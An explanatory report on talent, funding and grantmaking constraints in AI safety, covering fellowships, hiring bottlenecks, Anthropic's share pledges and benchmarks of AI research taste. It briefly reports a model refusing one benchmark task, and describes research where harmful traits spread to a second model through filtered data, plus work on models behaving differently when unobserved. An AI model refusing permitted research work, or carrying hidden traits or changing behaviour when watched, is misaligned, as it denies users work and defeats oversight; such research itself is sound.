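# Talent shortages in AI safety and how people choose what to research

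## How people come to work on AI safety

AI safety is research, policy and supporting work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Such harms include a criminal using a chatbot to plan an attack, or an AI system pursuing goals its developers never intended without anyone managing to stop it. The field was tiny until about 2020 and is still small. Most new researchers enter it through a fellowship. Fellowships are selective programmes, usually 8 to 12 weeks long, in which newcomers do a project with an established researcher as their mentor.

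### The work and who pays for it

Technical researchers study the AI systems themselves. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) gives a rough estimate that more than 80% of them do experiments, mostly on language models, while the rest do something closer to mathematics. For example, fellows in a program run by the AI company Anthropic had a model that favoured owls write sequences of numbers. They trained a second model on those numbers, and it came to favour owls too. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even when the data was rigorously filtered. The effect appeared only when both models shared a base model. Since developers often train new models on the output of older ones, a fault could spread this way without anyone seeing it in the data.

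In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) includes legal and policy research, lobbying, compliance, and drafting internal policies at AI companies in governance and policy work. Many of these jobs must be done in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship or a security clearance. Operations staff handle contracts, hiring and salaries. Field-builders, who recruit and train other people, run fellowships, give career advice, or tell donors where money would do the most good.

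People work on AI safety at AI companies, nonprofits, university groups and a few government bodies. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists about 75 people on safety work at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 40 at Anthropic. Most of the other organisations on its list have fewer than twenty.

Companies and governments pay for their own teams, while nonprofits and fellowships rely heavily on philanthropy. Zurek thinks well over half of the philanthropic money probably comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He cites an estimate from Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker, that roughly 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety.

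### The usual route

A physics student who is good at mathematics but has written little code might hear about AI risk from a student group at her university and sign up for a short online course. The usual provider is BlueDot, whose two introductory courses take five and six days. Both are easy to get into, and a certificate from either helps with later applications.

Next she needs engineering skill. ARENA, a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London, teaches people to build and analyze transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. The course materials are free online, so she can work through them alone if she doesn't get a place. A software engineer entering the field could move through this stage faster but would lack research experience.

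Fellowships are the next step, and they come in two tiers. The lower tier is part-time, unpaid and online. SPAR is the default entry point, and a student can fit it around her degree while she works toward a first solid research result, ideally a paper at a major machine-learning conference. *Roadmap through AI safety programs* says this will probably take several part-time fellowships in a row. The upper tier is full-time, paid and in person. According to the same guide, the typical person who gets in already has a first-author conference paper or something equivalent, though the guide offers only anecdotes as evidence.

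MATS, the best known of the upper-tier programmes, runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley and London. Fellows in the January 2027 cohort will get $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel, and a computing budget (up to $16,000 a month on the technical tracks). Each fellow has a mentor and a research manager. Afterwards, fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and more than 80% of applicants get it. AI companies have also started their own programmes. Anthropic's came first, and OpenAI has a pilot running from September 2026 to February 2027.

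AI governance has similar programs. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes one in which participants do a research project under expert guidance, working on policy questions instead of experiments. Much less is available for people who do not want to do research.

After the fellowship, the student looks for a job at a company, a nonprofit or a government institute, or for a grant to work independently. Some fellows start organisations, and others take another fellowship. *Roadmap through AI safety programs* estimates that the whole transition takes several months if things go well and a year or more in the median case.

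Careers don't always follow this ladder. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine of the more advanced fellowships. Only 12.4% had done another fellowship beforehand, and 11.1% did one afterwards. The first figure is probably too low, because people tend to leave junior programmes off their profiles, but many fellows still seem to arrive from outside the sequence.

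Upper-tier fellowships reject most applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) reports on rejection letters from more than twenty organisations. Almost half of the letters recommend BlueDot, which is little help to applicants who have already finished its courses.

### Where the research agenda gets chosen

A research agenda is a set of related research questions based on a view of what would make AI safer. Our student acquires one somewhere along this route, at a moment that is easy to miss because it looks like a step in an application form.

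MATS divides its fellowship into tracks, such as empirical research or policy, and each track into streams. One or more mentors with a shared agenda lead each stream. Applicants first submit a general application with two long answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who pass then apply to particular streams and rank them, though applicants on the empirical track must first pass standard assessments of coding and research taste (skill at judging which questions and experiments are worth pursuing). Mentors also rank the applicants, and a matching process determines the offers. In the latest round, the general application closed on 6 September and applicants chose streams the same month. Applicants who had not already compared agendas therefore had a few weeks at most to do so, while also taking the tests.

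The work of applying draws people's attention towards particular mentors. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged about 22 hours on a MATS application that did not lead to an offer, including 13 hours on applications to individual streams. Applicants could propose a project at that stage or wait to discuss it with the mentor after acceptance, so some people choose a mentor before they know their exact research question.

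*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) describes how applicants read mentors' project pages and make an educated guess at each senior researcher's theory of change, the causal steps by which the work is supposed to lead to a good outcome. Garg calls fellowship projects "more like a bet than a menu". The mentors and programmes make that bet when they decide what to train people in. A newcomer who meets the field this way sees the agendas that have a mentor with a free place that season.

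Applicants still have some choice over what they research. They can read widely first and apply only to the streams they prefer after comparing them, and some of GovAI's 2026 fellows used their summer to extend work they had already begun. MATS also has a residency of 6 to 24 months for people pursuing their own agenda, but it takes at most 30 people a year, according to Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*. No one knows how many fellows have weighed rival agendas by the time they rank mentors.

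There is some evidence that a first choice of topic is hard to undo, which makes it matter more. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 round, reports that language models graded applicants to the empirical track on research skills (half the total), technical execution (35%) and soft skills (15%). The research score was then multiplied by 1.0 for experience directly relevant to the chosen streams, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. Someone with full marks and a distant background would therefore lose a fifth of the possible total. This is a sensible way to find people who can start quickly, but it also means that after a first project, perhaps picked because a SPAR mentor had room, it is easier to get another on the same topic than on a different one.

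### The size of the field and of the intake

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, from September 2025, is the latest count of the whole field that is at all reliable. It estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The compiler used an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites and estimated the staff of each.

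One commenter on the post thought its count was too low, because many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation and Chinese institutes were largely missing. Another, who works at a Cambridge centre listed at 25 people, thought that figure was too high and that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work belonged in the count.

Definitions make an even bigger difference at the AI companies. The 2025 list has 25 people at OpenAI. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), made a rough count of safety staff. Mentat's *AI safety 373 people* reports her total as about 373 at four companies, including some 200 at OpenAI. Hiring cannot plausibly explain an eightfold difference in six months, so the two counts must use different definitions of "safety". *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced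 talent* (2026) gives a range of "roughly 1,100 to a few thousand", which is about as precise as the evidence allows.

Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026. The estimate comes from Zurek's own research, which was unpublished when the post appeared in spring 2026, so nobody else could check which programmes it included. It probably counts some people more than once, since 21.5% of the alumni in Clay's data had done more than one fellowship. MATS has about 120 fellows in a cohort, so it accounts for only a small part of the total.

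Zurek also reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, from the same unpublished research. The figures for individual programmes vary a good deal:

| Programme | Acceptance rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | about 20% | For people who applied to 3–5 projects; cited in *Roadmap through AI safety programs* |
| MATS, winter 2026 | 8% | Hearsay, passed on by yeedrag |
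| MATS, summer 2026 | 5.7% | 126 offers from 2,203 applications, in MATS's selection analysis |
| Anthropic Fellows, autumn 2025 | at most 1.6% | 32 participants from more than 2,000 applications, in *Roadmap through AI safety programs* |
| Full-time fellowships in general | 3–10% | A guess in *Roadmap through AI safety programs* |

The summer 2026 figure for MATS is the most reliable, because it comes with numbers for every stage, and it is well above 3%. "Below 3%" may well be true of many programmes, but it can't describe the typical place, because filling 2,000 places at a 3% acceptance rate would take about 66,000 applications a year. These rates are also per application, so a person who applies to six fellowships has a better chance of getting into at least one than any single rate suggests, though not six times better, since the programmes look for similar things.

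MATS now says that 75% of its alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. In spring 2026 it gave a figure of 80% for those who graduated before 2025, so the drop may only reflect that recent graduates have had less time to find a job. Clay estimated around 80% across nine fellowships, but warned that the estimate was done quickly and without a formal definition of a safety job. It also leaves out anyone who did not mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field are more likely to omit it. About 30 of the alumni (4.5%) were at leading AI companies but not on safety teams. Zurek doubts that the true rate for all advanced fellowships is much above 80% and sees several reasons why it could be lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

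These numbers do not fit together very well. If 2,000 people finish a fellowship in 2026 and 80% of them stay, the field gains 1,600 people in one year, more than its entire 2025 headcount. The growth curve fitted to that headcount has technical staff rising by 21% a year, or about 130 people. Some of the gap comes from people who do two fellowships, and some from part-time fellows who go back to a degree or a job. The headcount is also probably too low. But these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap, and the rest is most likely people who have trained for the field and not found a job in it.

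Yet AI safety organisations report that they struggle to hire, especially senior researchers who can supervise others. What does the field lack, if not applicants? And how should someone like the physics student decide what to work on, when she has until the end of the month to rank a list of mentors?

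## What it means to say the field lacks people rather than money

In 2015, the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours argued in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* that some causes need skilled people more than donations. The article spread this idea through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note warning that the term "talent gaps" had confused people and that it was more useful to name the particular skills a field needs. People still describe AI safety as talent constrained, but they don't all mean the same thing.

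### A definition and how to test it

A field is talent constrained if one more suitable person would add more to it than the money it costs to employ them. Suppose a new researcher costs a research group $200,000 a year in salary, computing and office space. The group is talent constrained if getting a suitable researcher for free would help its work more than getting an extra $200,000.

80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* defines talent constraint slightly differently. It compares taking a job at the organisation with "earning to give", which means working elsewhere and donating part of the salary. 80,000 Hours admits a flaw in a footnote. Suppose one organisation needs a chief operating officer, another needs a community organiser, and each would gain equally from its hire. The operating officer could have earned and donated a great deal elsewhere, but the organiser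 couldn't. The definition therefore counts the organisation looking for an organiser as more talent constrained, although its need is no greater. Comparing the person with the cost of the job avoids this problem.

The word "suitable" matters because a group can pass the test and still have no use for most of its applicants. Employing someone also takes up a supervisor's time. A junior researcher might need half a day a week from a senior colleague who has no time to spare, and an extra $200,000 doesn't free up that time.

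As an example, *Talent vs. funding constraints* compares two organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable to hire. The other has less than $1 million, which only just covers its current costs, and can't afford to hire the good people who write to it. The first mainly lacks people, and the second mainly lacks money. Several organisations told 80,000 Hours in a 2018 survey that they lacked neither. Limited management capacity, the effort of coordinating a larger team, or uncertainty about their own plans may have held them back instead.

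People often confuse a shortage of suitable candidates with a shortage of applicants, funded posts or supervisors. An employer would notice different things in each case:

| What is scarce | What the employer notices | What could help within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable candidates | Many people apply, but the post stays open | Recruiting people with the right background from other fields |
| Applicants | Hardly anyone applies | Publicity |
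| Funded posts | Good candidates apply, but there is no money to pay them | Donations |
| Supervisors | There is money and there are promising juniors, but nobody has time to train them | Hiring senior staff or freeing up their time |

AI safety as a whole is not short of applicants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports anecdotes of openings that drew hundreds of applications, even for operations and field-building jobs, which few programmes train people for. In these anecdotes, almost none of the applicants met the employer's expectations.

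A shortage of supervisors is a shortage of senior talent. A group without enough supervisors might gain very little from another junior researcher, but one more senior researcher might let it take on several juniors. So a group can be talent constrained at the senior level and still have more good juniors than it can use.

### Why programmes reject so many people while employers keep searching

Many fellowships reject more than 97% of applications, even though employers in the same field can't find staff. Rejection rates are this high partly because people apply to several programmes. If 10,000 people compete for 2,000 places and each applies six times, programmes accept 3.3% of applications, although a fifth of the people get a place. A high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence about whether employers have the staff they need.

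An employer can be short of people and still reject most applicants. 80,000 Hours puts the usual acceptance rate for a job at 1–10% of applicants, so an employer three times as keen to hire would accept only 3–30%. The hardest jobs to fill also tend to be those that need a rare mix of skills, so a shortage can be a sign that most people can't help fill it.

The supervisor shortage explains much of the rest. Fellowships need experienced researchers as mentors, and employers need the same people to manage junior staff. If there are too few, fellowships offer fewer places and employers have senior vacancies, while more and more juniors compete for the remaining places and jobs.

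But a lack of mentors doesn't explain every rejection. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, including at least a few of the 15 to 20 that prepare people for governance work. Perhaps the applicants they rejected weren't good enough, or perhaps the programmes failed to recognise the good ones. Zurek thinks programmes do lose promising people for fairly random reasons, because even the best assessment methods only moderately predict job performance, and staff who receive thousands of applications can't spend long on each.

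### What employers told MATS

The most direct evidence on supervision comes from MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted 23 interviews for MATS with hiring managers, research leads and funders, then analysed the results and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field and included AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety organisations, think tanks, government bodies and funders. The interviews dealt mainly with technical work, and fewer covered governance.

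Teichman concluded that the lack of senior people who can supervise others is a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Even when an organisation has money, each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of mentoring drops. Organisations therefore become extremely selective and look for people who can contribute right away with little supervision, usually experienced researchers.

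Organisations are very afraid of hiring the wrong person, since a weak hire uses up supervision that they can't replace. So they give the most weight to a recommendation from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Fellowships matter so much for getting a job partly because a mentor watches the fellow work for about three months. Some organisations found even that too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials instead, which would produce less research but let them see four or five times as many people.

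Some larger organisations, by contrast, had the capacity to grow, but internal rules on headcount stopped them, so fellows hoping to work there faced a shortage of posts.

The interviews have limits. The report describes itself as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't give the number of interviewees who named supervision as their main problem. Teichman spoke to employers and funders, so the report leaves out the views of the people they turned down. A reader asked whether the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, and the reply was that MATS had not formally checked.

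MATS also has an interest in the answer. It trains newcomers and depends on donations, including from Coefficient Giving. Some of the report's recommendations, such as a standard evaluation of each fellow by their mentor, are for programmes like its own. But the finding that employers can't absorb the existing juniors is awkward for an organisation that trains juniors, which makes it somewhat more believable.

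The other main studies don't provide independent confirmation. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion about senior researchers partly by citing Teichman. Zurek warns that the review as a whole relies heavily on MATS and on grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. The review also cites research by BlueDot, which trains newcomers too.

### A worked illustration

Suppose 2,000 people finish fellowships in a year, and 200 senior researchers can each take on two juniors that year (both supervisor figures are invented). The field can then supervise 400 of the 2,000. The other 1,600 have to find work that needs no supervision, do another fellowship or leave.

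Suppose employers already have the money for those 400 jobs, and a donor offers to pay for 1,000 more. The field still takes on only 400 people that year, because nobody is free to supervise the rest.

But if employers could afford only 300 juniors, money would be the limit. A donor could then fund 100 more jobs before supervisors ran out of time. The number of fellows the field can take on is the smallest of three numbers: suitable fellows, funded jobs, and places with a supervisor. There are rough estimates of how many people finish fellowships, but hardly any data on funded jobs or supervisor places, which is why people can argue about them for so long.

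The real share of fellows who find work is probably much higher than 20%, even if Clay's estimate of around 80% is too optimistic. Some fellows need no supervisor, and senior researchers can take on a third junior, though they would then supervise all three less well.

Money can also help over a longer period. A donor could pay for research managers, who take over part of the supervision and don't need to be great researchers, although Zurek reports that they are particularly hard to find. Juniors also become seniors, and if a quarter of the 400 could supervise others after three years, there would be 300 supervisors and 600 places. The illustration therefore supports a claim only about a single year, and doesn't show that donations are useless.

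### The case that posts and money are the real limit

Many people who have applied for these jobs don't believe that the field lacks talent. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why organisations with money don't create more jobs when hundreds of people with excellent credentials apply for each one. Nick suggested that there may simply be few openings, with everyone "trying to get through the same narrow door".

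Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, said that applicants with great credentials often don't fit the job, because it needs a particular set of skills and a lot of background knowledge. He also said that organisations that want more people working on a problem don't necessarily have the managers to take them on.

Nick replied that when technology companies urgently needed staff during the pandemic, they hired quickly and trained people who weren't a perfect fit. He asked why, if AI safety lacks managers, the field doesn't spend its available money on middle managers and training. Another commenter, Ian Turner, gave a better answer than "scaling is hard" when he pointed out that a company hiring at scale, such as Google, can take more risks on each person. Most AI safety organisations have fewer than twenty staff, so one bad hire can take up a large part of a manager's year.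 That explains why a single organisation hesitates, but not why funders as a group couldn't pay for more management training.

In the same discussion, Alex Parry thought that effective altruist organisations hadn't lacked talent for a long time, "at least not in a raw numbers sense". According to Parry, they said they needed experienced managers, but then preferred candidates with a couple of years inside the movement to people who had held much more responsibility elsewhere. This is weak evidence about AI safety, because Parry was discussing effective altruism in general and drawing on conversations with mid-career professionals. But if Parry is right, employers cause some of the shortage of supervisors themselves.

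An economist might add that employers who can't find staff should pay more. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten people on equal pay that raises all salaries by 10% to attract one more. The rises for existing staff add up to a full salary, so the new person effectively costs about twice as much as anyone did before. That is a real obstacle for a small nonprofit. Still, an organisation that has the money and says a hire would be worth several times the salary ought to pay that much. If it won't, there is some reason to doubt how much it values the hire.

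Other critics think money itself is short, and they have been arguing with the field's largest funder. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, May 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a grantmaking team at Coefficient Giving, appealed for people to apply for jobs there. He expected the organisation to give out around $1 billion for AI work in 2026 from its main backer, Good Ventures, and wrote that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions unspent for another year.

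An anonymous commenter thought this seemed to conflict with what rejected applicants hear. The commenter wrote that heads of organisations, when pressed, say "they simply don't have enough funding". The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, made the point more precisely, saying he could name "five organizations that can absorb an extra $10 million" and do good with it. The fund brings in people for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to groups like these. He asked why, if that works, Coefficient Giving needs so many more staff before it can do the same.

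lukeprog replied that a good organisation might have a funding gap for several reasons:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and other money is scarcer.
- It could use more money well, but Coefficient Giving thinks the same money would do more good elsewhere.
- It has only recently become able to spend more, and nobody has had time to look at it again.
- It is waiting in a queue for someone to investigate it.

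The queue and the missing second look both come from a shortage of grantmakers, but the organisation experiences them as a shortage of money, and so does the fellow it can't hire. An organisation that wants other donors is short of the kind of money it wants. When Coefficient Giving judges that a grant would do more good elsewhere, the organisation it passes over can fairly say that it is limited by funding, even though the funder has plenty. Both sides can therefore be right about particular organisations. They disagree about how many organisations are in each position, and neither side has counted them.

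### Who can give the money away

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that the field has 30 to 60 grantmakers, counting only people who investigate and recommend grants. Hazell spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and similar roles raises the count to perhaps 70 to 90. Hazell expected the field's grants to pass $1 billion in 2026, or about $17–33 million for each person in the narrower count.

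While working at Coefficient Giving, Hazell regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals fail or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them. Other major funders have told 80,000 Hours that staff capacity limits how much they give. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that the field needs dozens of new grantmakers.

Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on lukeprog's post, doubted that the shortage was so severe. He assumed about 1,400 people in AI safety and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people for each grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker handles about three organisations. The real load should be even lighter, since companies and governments pay many of the 1,400, and renewing a grant to a well-known organisation takes less work than making a new one.

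A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with the number of people who could be working on AI safety if someone funded them. Much of the work now consists of spotting a gap, planning an organisation to fill it and searching for a founder, which takes far more time per dollar than reading applications. Abramovitch accepted that it takes longer, but wasn't convinced. He answered that if there is a lot of money and too little to spend it on, perhaps some grantmakers should do the work themselves.

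He has a point, since someone who could plan a new organisation and judge its founders might be able to found one. Whether they should depends on how much their grants achieve beyond what other funders would have paid for, which can't be worked out from the ratio of grantmakers to researchers. The testimony about good proposals left waiting is better evidence of a shortage, but it comes from people who were recruiting grantmakers or had recently been grantmakers themselves. A published count of proposals that funders turned down purely for lack of time would be more convincing.

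Funders could also spend less time on each grant. Hazell has the impression that they already investigate grants less rigorously than they did a year earlier. Hiring faster is difficult because, as in research, new staff need experienced managers. lukeprog often hires generalist grantmakers straight from university, but can take on only so many before the team needs more managers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Longview Philanthropy, another funder, grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Zurek guesses that growing much faster might lower the quality of the work.

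### Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff

The field may receive much more money in the future. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and many of its staff have pledged shares too. Anthropic priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November and began trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026), so its shareholders will eventually be able to sell their shares.

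The value of the pledges has changed quickly. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' pledge at the latest private share price. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the same pledge at $112 billion, using the offer price. The shares closed their first day at $97.17 and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November. *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported a close of $91.88 on 4 December, which makes the founders' pledge worth about $124 billion.

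None of the money pledged by Anthropic or its founders and staff is committed to AI safety. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. The founders haven't settled the amounts, timing or recipients. Staff pledges are further along. About half of staff take part in a donation programme in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer ones. Canelakes cites an estimate of $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion in matching shares, at $95 a share. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $78 billion at the 4 December price, into a Public Benefit Fund, but hasn't announced when the fund will start paying out.

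AI safety will have to compete for this money with other causes, and Pollard describes charities in global health and animal welfare that are also preparing for it. But even a small share would be large by the field's standards. If the founders kept their pledge and a tenth of the pledged money went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive about $1.2 billion a year at the current price, more than Coefficient Giving expected to give out for AI from Good Ventures in 2026. The field would then need many more people who can choose grants and many more supervisors in the organisations that receive them.

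*We need unhobbled donors* argues that the money will also come slowly and unevenly, so "the days of being constrained by capital aren't over", and donors who can give quickly should do so now. The rules on selling shares support this, at least for the coming months. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders are restricted for up to a year, though they may be able to sell some shares after about six months. Donors can also put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable giving, and leave them there, because it has no yearly minimum payout. A nonprofit that wants to hire someone from this winter's fellowships will mostly have to find the salary elsewhere.

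## Which research skills are scarce, and how AI changes that

In 2024, most AI safety employers wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly. AI systems now do much of that work, and employers have started to look for other skills.

### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) draws on these interviews to sort researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments within an existing agenda and use each result to design the next experiment. Connectors create agendas by linking theories of how AI could go wrong to experiments that researchers can do today. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but mainly help other people work, for example by managing projects.

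If three people had divided up the owl experiment, the connector would have suspected that a model can pass on its traits through unrelated data, and seen why this would matter for safety. The iterator would have trained the models, tried other traits and base models, and discovered that the effect disappears when the base models differ. The amplifier would have secured computing time, kept the project on schedule and made sure AI developers heard about the result. Real people fit these types less neatly, especially once they have some experience.

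This is what employers and funders wanted in 2024:

| Type of organisation | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10–30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The AI companies had a long backlog of experiments and wanted people to work through it. Small organisations usually start from one connector's idea, so they had little use for a second connector. As they approached 20 staff, they began to need amplifiers to manage people and projects. Funders of independent researchers preferred proposals within a few promising directions to many speculative new agendas.

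Employers weren't against new ideas in general, but one interviewee complained that there were "a lot of 'idea guys' around who don't actually have very good ideas". According to yams and colleagues, inexperienced connectors tend to contribute little, while experienced ones can change the direction of the field. MATS received many applications from inexperienced connectors, whom hardly anyone wanted to hire.

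The types also take different amounts of time to train. A good engineer from another field may need six months or more to become a useful iterator. Amplifiers can bring management experience from almost any industry. Connectors take much longer, because people get better at reasoning about AI safety mainly by doing a lot of it, ideally while arguing with experts, who have little time. Connectors are also hard to recognise. A CV and a coding test are good evidence of an iterator's ability, but the interviewees mostly thought that spotting a good connector takes several experts and weeks of conversation.

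### What had changed by late 2025

In the late-2025 interviews, technical employers still wanted iterators most, preferably experienced ones. But most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over the daily work of running experiments. In a reply to a reader, MATS Research added that AI companies expected AI to largely replace iterators' skills within a few years, and were looking for a cross between an iterator and a connector, or at least iterators with "extreme research taste".

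MATS called research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. It counts choosing a project of the right size and setting priorities without constant guidance as part of taste. In 2024, however, several growing organisations looking for amplifiers said that people with strong taste and vision tended to be worse at compromise, and they preferred candidates who were easy to work with.

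All this is evidence of whom employers expected to hire, and they may end up hiring different kinds of people. MATS Research suggested that training people to set agendas might do more for the field than training more iterators, even though employers were still asking for iterators.

### The claim that automation raises the bar

The people MATS interviewed had seen AI tools help senior engineers more than junior ones, because senior engineers noticed when an AI had designed something badly and told it what to fix. Junior engineers often accepted what they got and ended up with tangled code that someone had to rewrite. Their organisations therefore expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems.

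It has since become clearer that AI is taking over the technical work. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumed that the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Even so, newcomers whose main skill is writing experiment code now compete with fast, cheap coding agents.

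But the claim also assumes that AI will stay worse than people at judgement. If AI catches up, automation won't make human judgement more valuable for long.

### TasteVal

The best test of this so far is the benchmark in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). It has eight open-ended tasks in AI research and development, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

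In each task, the model under test tries to get the highest possible score on some measure. It describes an experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single high-end chip and reports the results. The first model then chooses what to try next. It can continue until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Because Opus 4.8 writes the code for every model tested, differences in coding skill should hardly affect the result.

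Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coder and budget, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject. They compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. If that expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model reached it in 10, the model was twice as efficient.

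Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, averaged over seven tasks (it refused an eighth). Its lead is fairly certain, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including pay. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. The leading models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. Almost all of the MATS interviews took place before that change.

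The models' final scores, ignoring how much chip time they used, have improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. The strongest experts were also more careful. They first measured how much the score varied by chance between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

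Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a truly new component. The human submissions had no new components either. About 92% of them used published methods unchanged, alone or in combination, and the rest modified a published method.

The experts weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. TasteVal therefore compares AI with people who lack a tool they would have at work, and doesn't measure how much an expert would add to Opus 5.5.

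### Choosing an experiment and choosing a problem

Suppose the physics student is studying whether better filtering can stop models from passing on hidden traits. She might next try a stricter filter or repeat the test on a larger model. *TastyBench*, a related attempt to measure research taste, calls such decisions tactical and compares them to choosing how to climb a mountain. Deciding that hidden traits deserved a year of her time, rather than, say, whether models behave differently when nobody is watching, was more like choosing which mountain to climb.

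TasteVal measured only how well models choose experiments once someone has given them a problem. Jaffe and Sherburn list the choice of problems among the important parts of research taste that they didn't measure. Employers who ask for research taste mean choosing both problems and experiments, and setting an agenda depends mostly on choosing problems.

In an additional experiment that was closer to ordinary research, they hid the scoring method on four tasks, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54. With only four tasks the drop could be chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. Still, a drop would make sense, and it would matter for AI safety, where researchers often lack a good score, such as an agreed measure of how likely a model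 is to deceive its users.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests something closer to choosing problems. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, reached 60% at its highest effort setting, compared with 50% for guessing.

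People still seem better than AI models at judging which safety projects are worth doing, but the evidence is weak. Fable 5 is older than the models that did best on TasteVal. An AI model wrote all the proposals, so the test doesn't show whether people have better ideas of their own. The benchmark also rewards agreement with researchers, so if the field underrated some problem, a model that rated it correctly would lose marks.

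### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

Benchmarks can't show how much all this speeds up research inside a company. In the most direct attempt to find out, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, looked at internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

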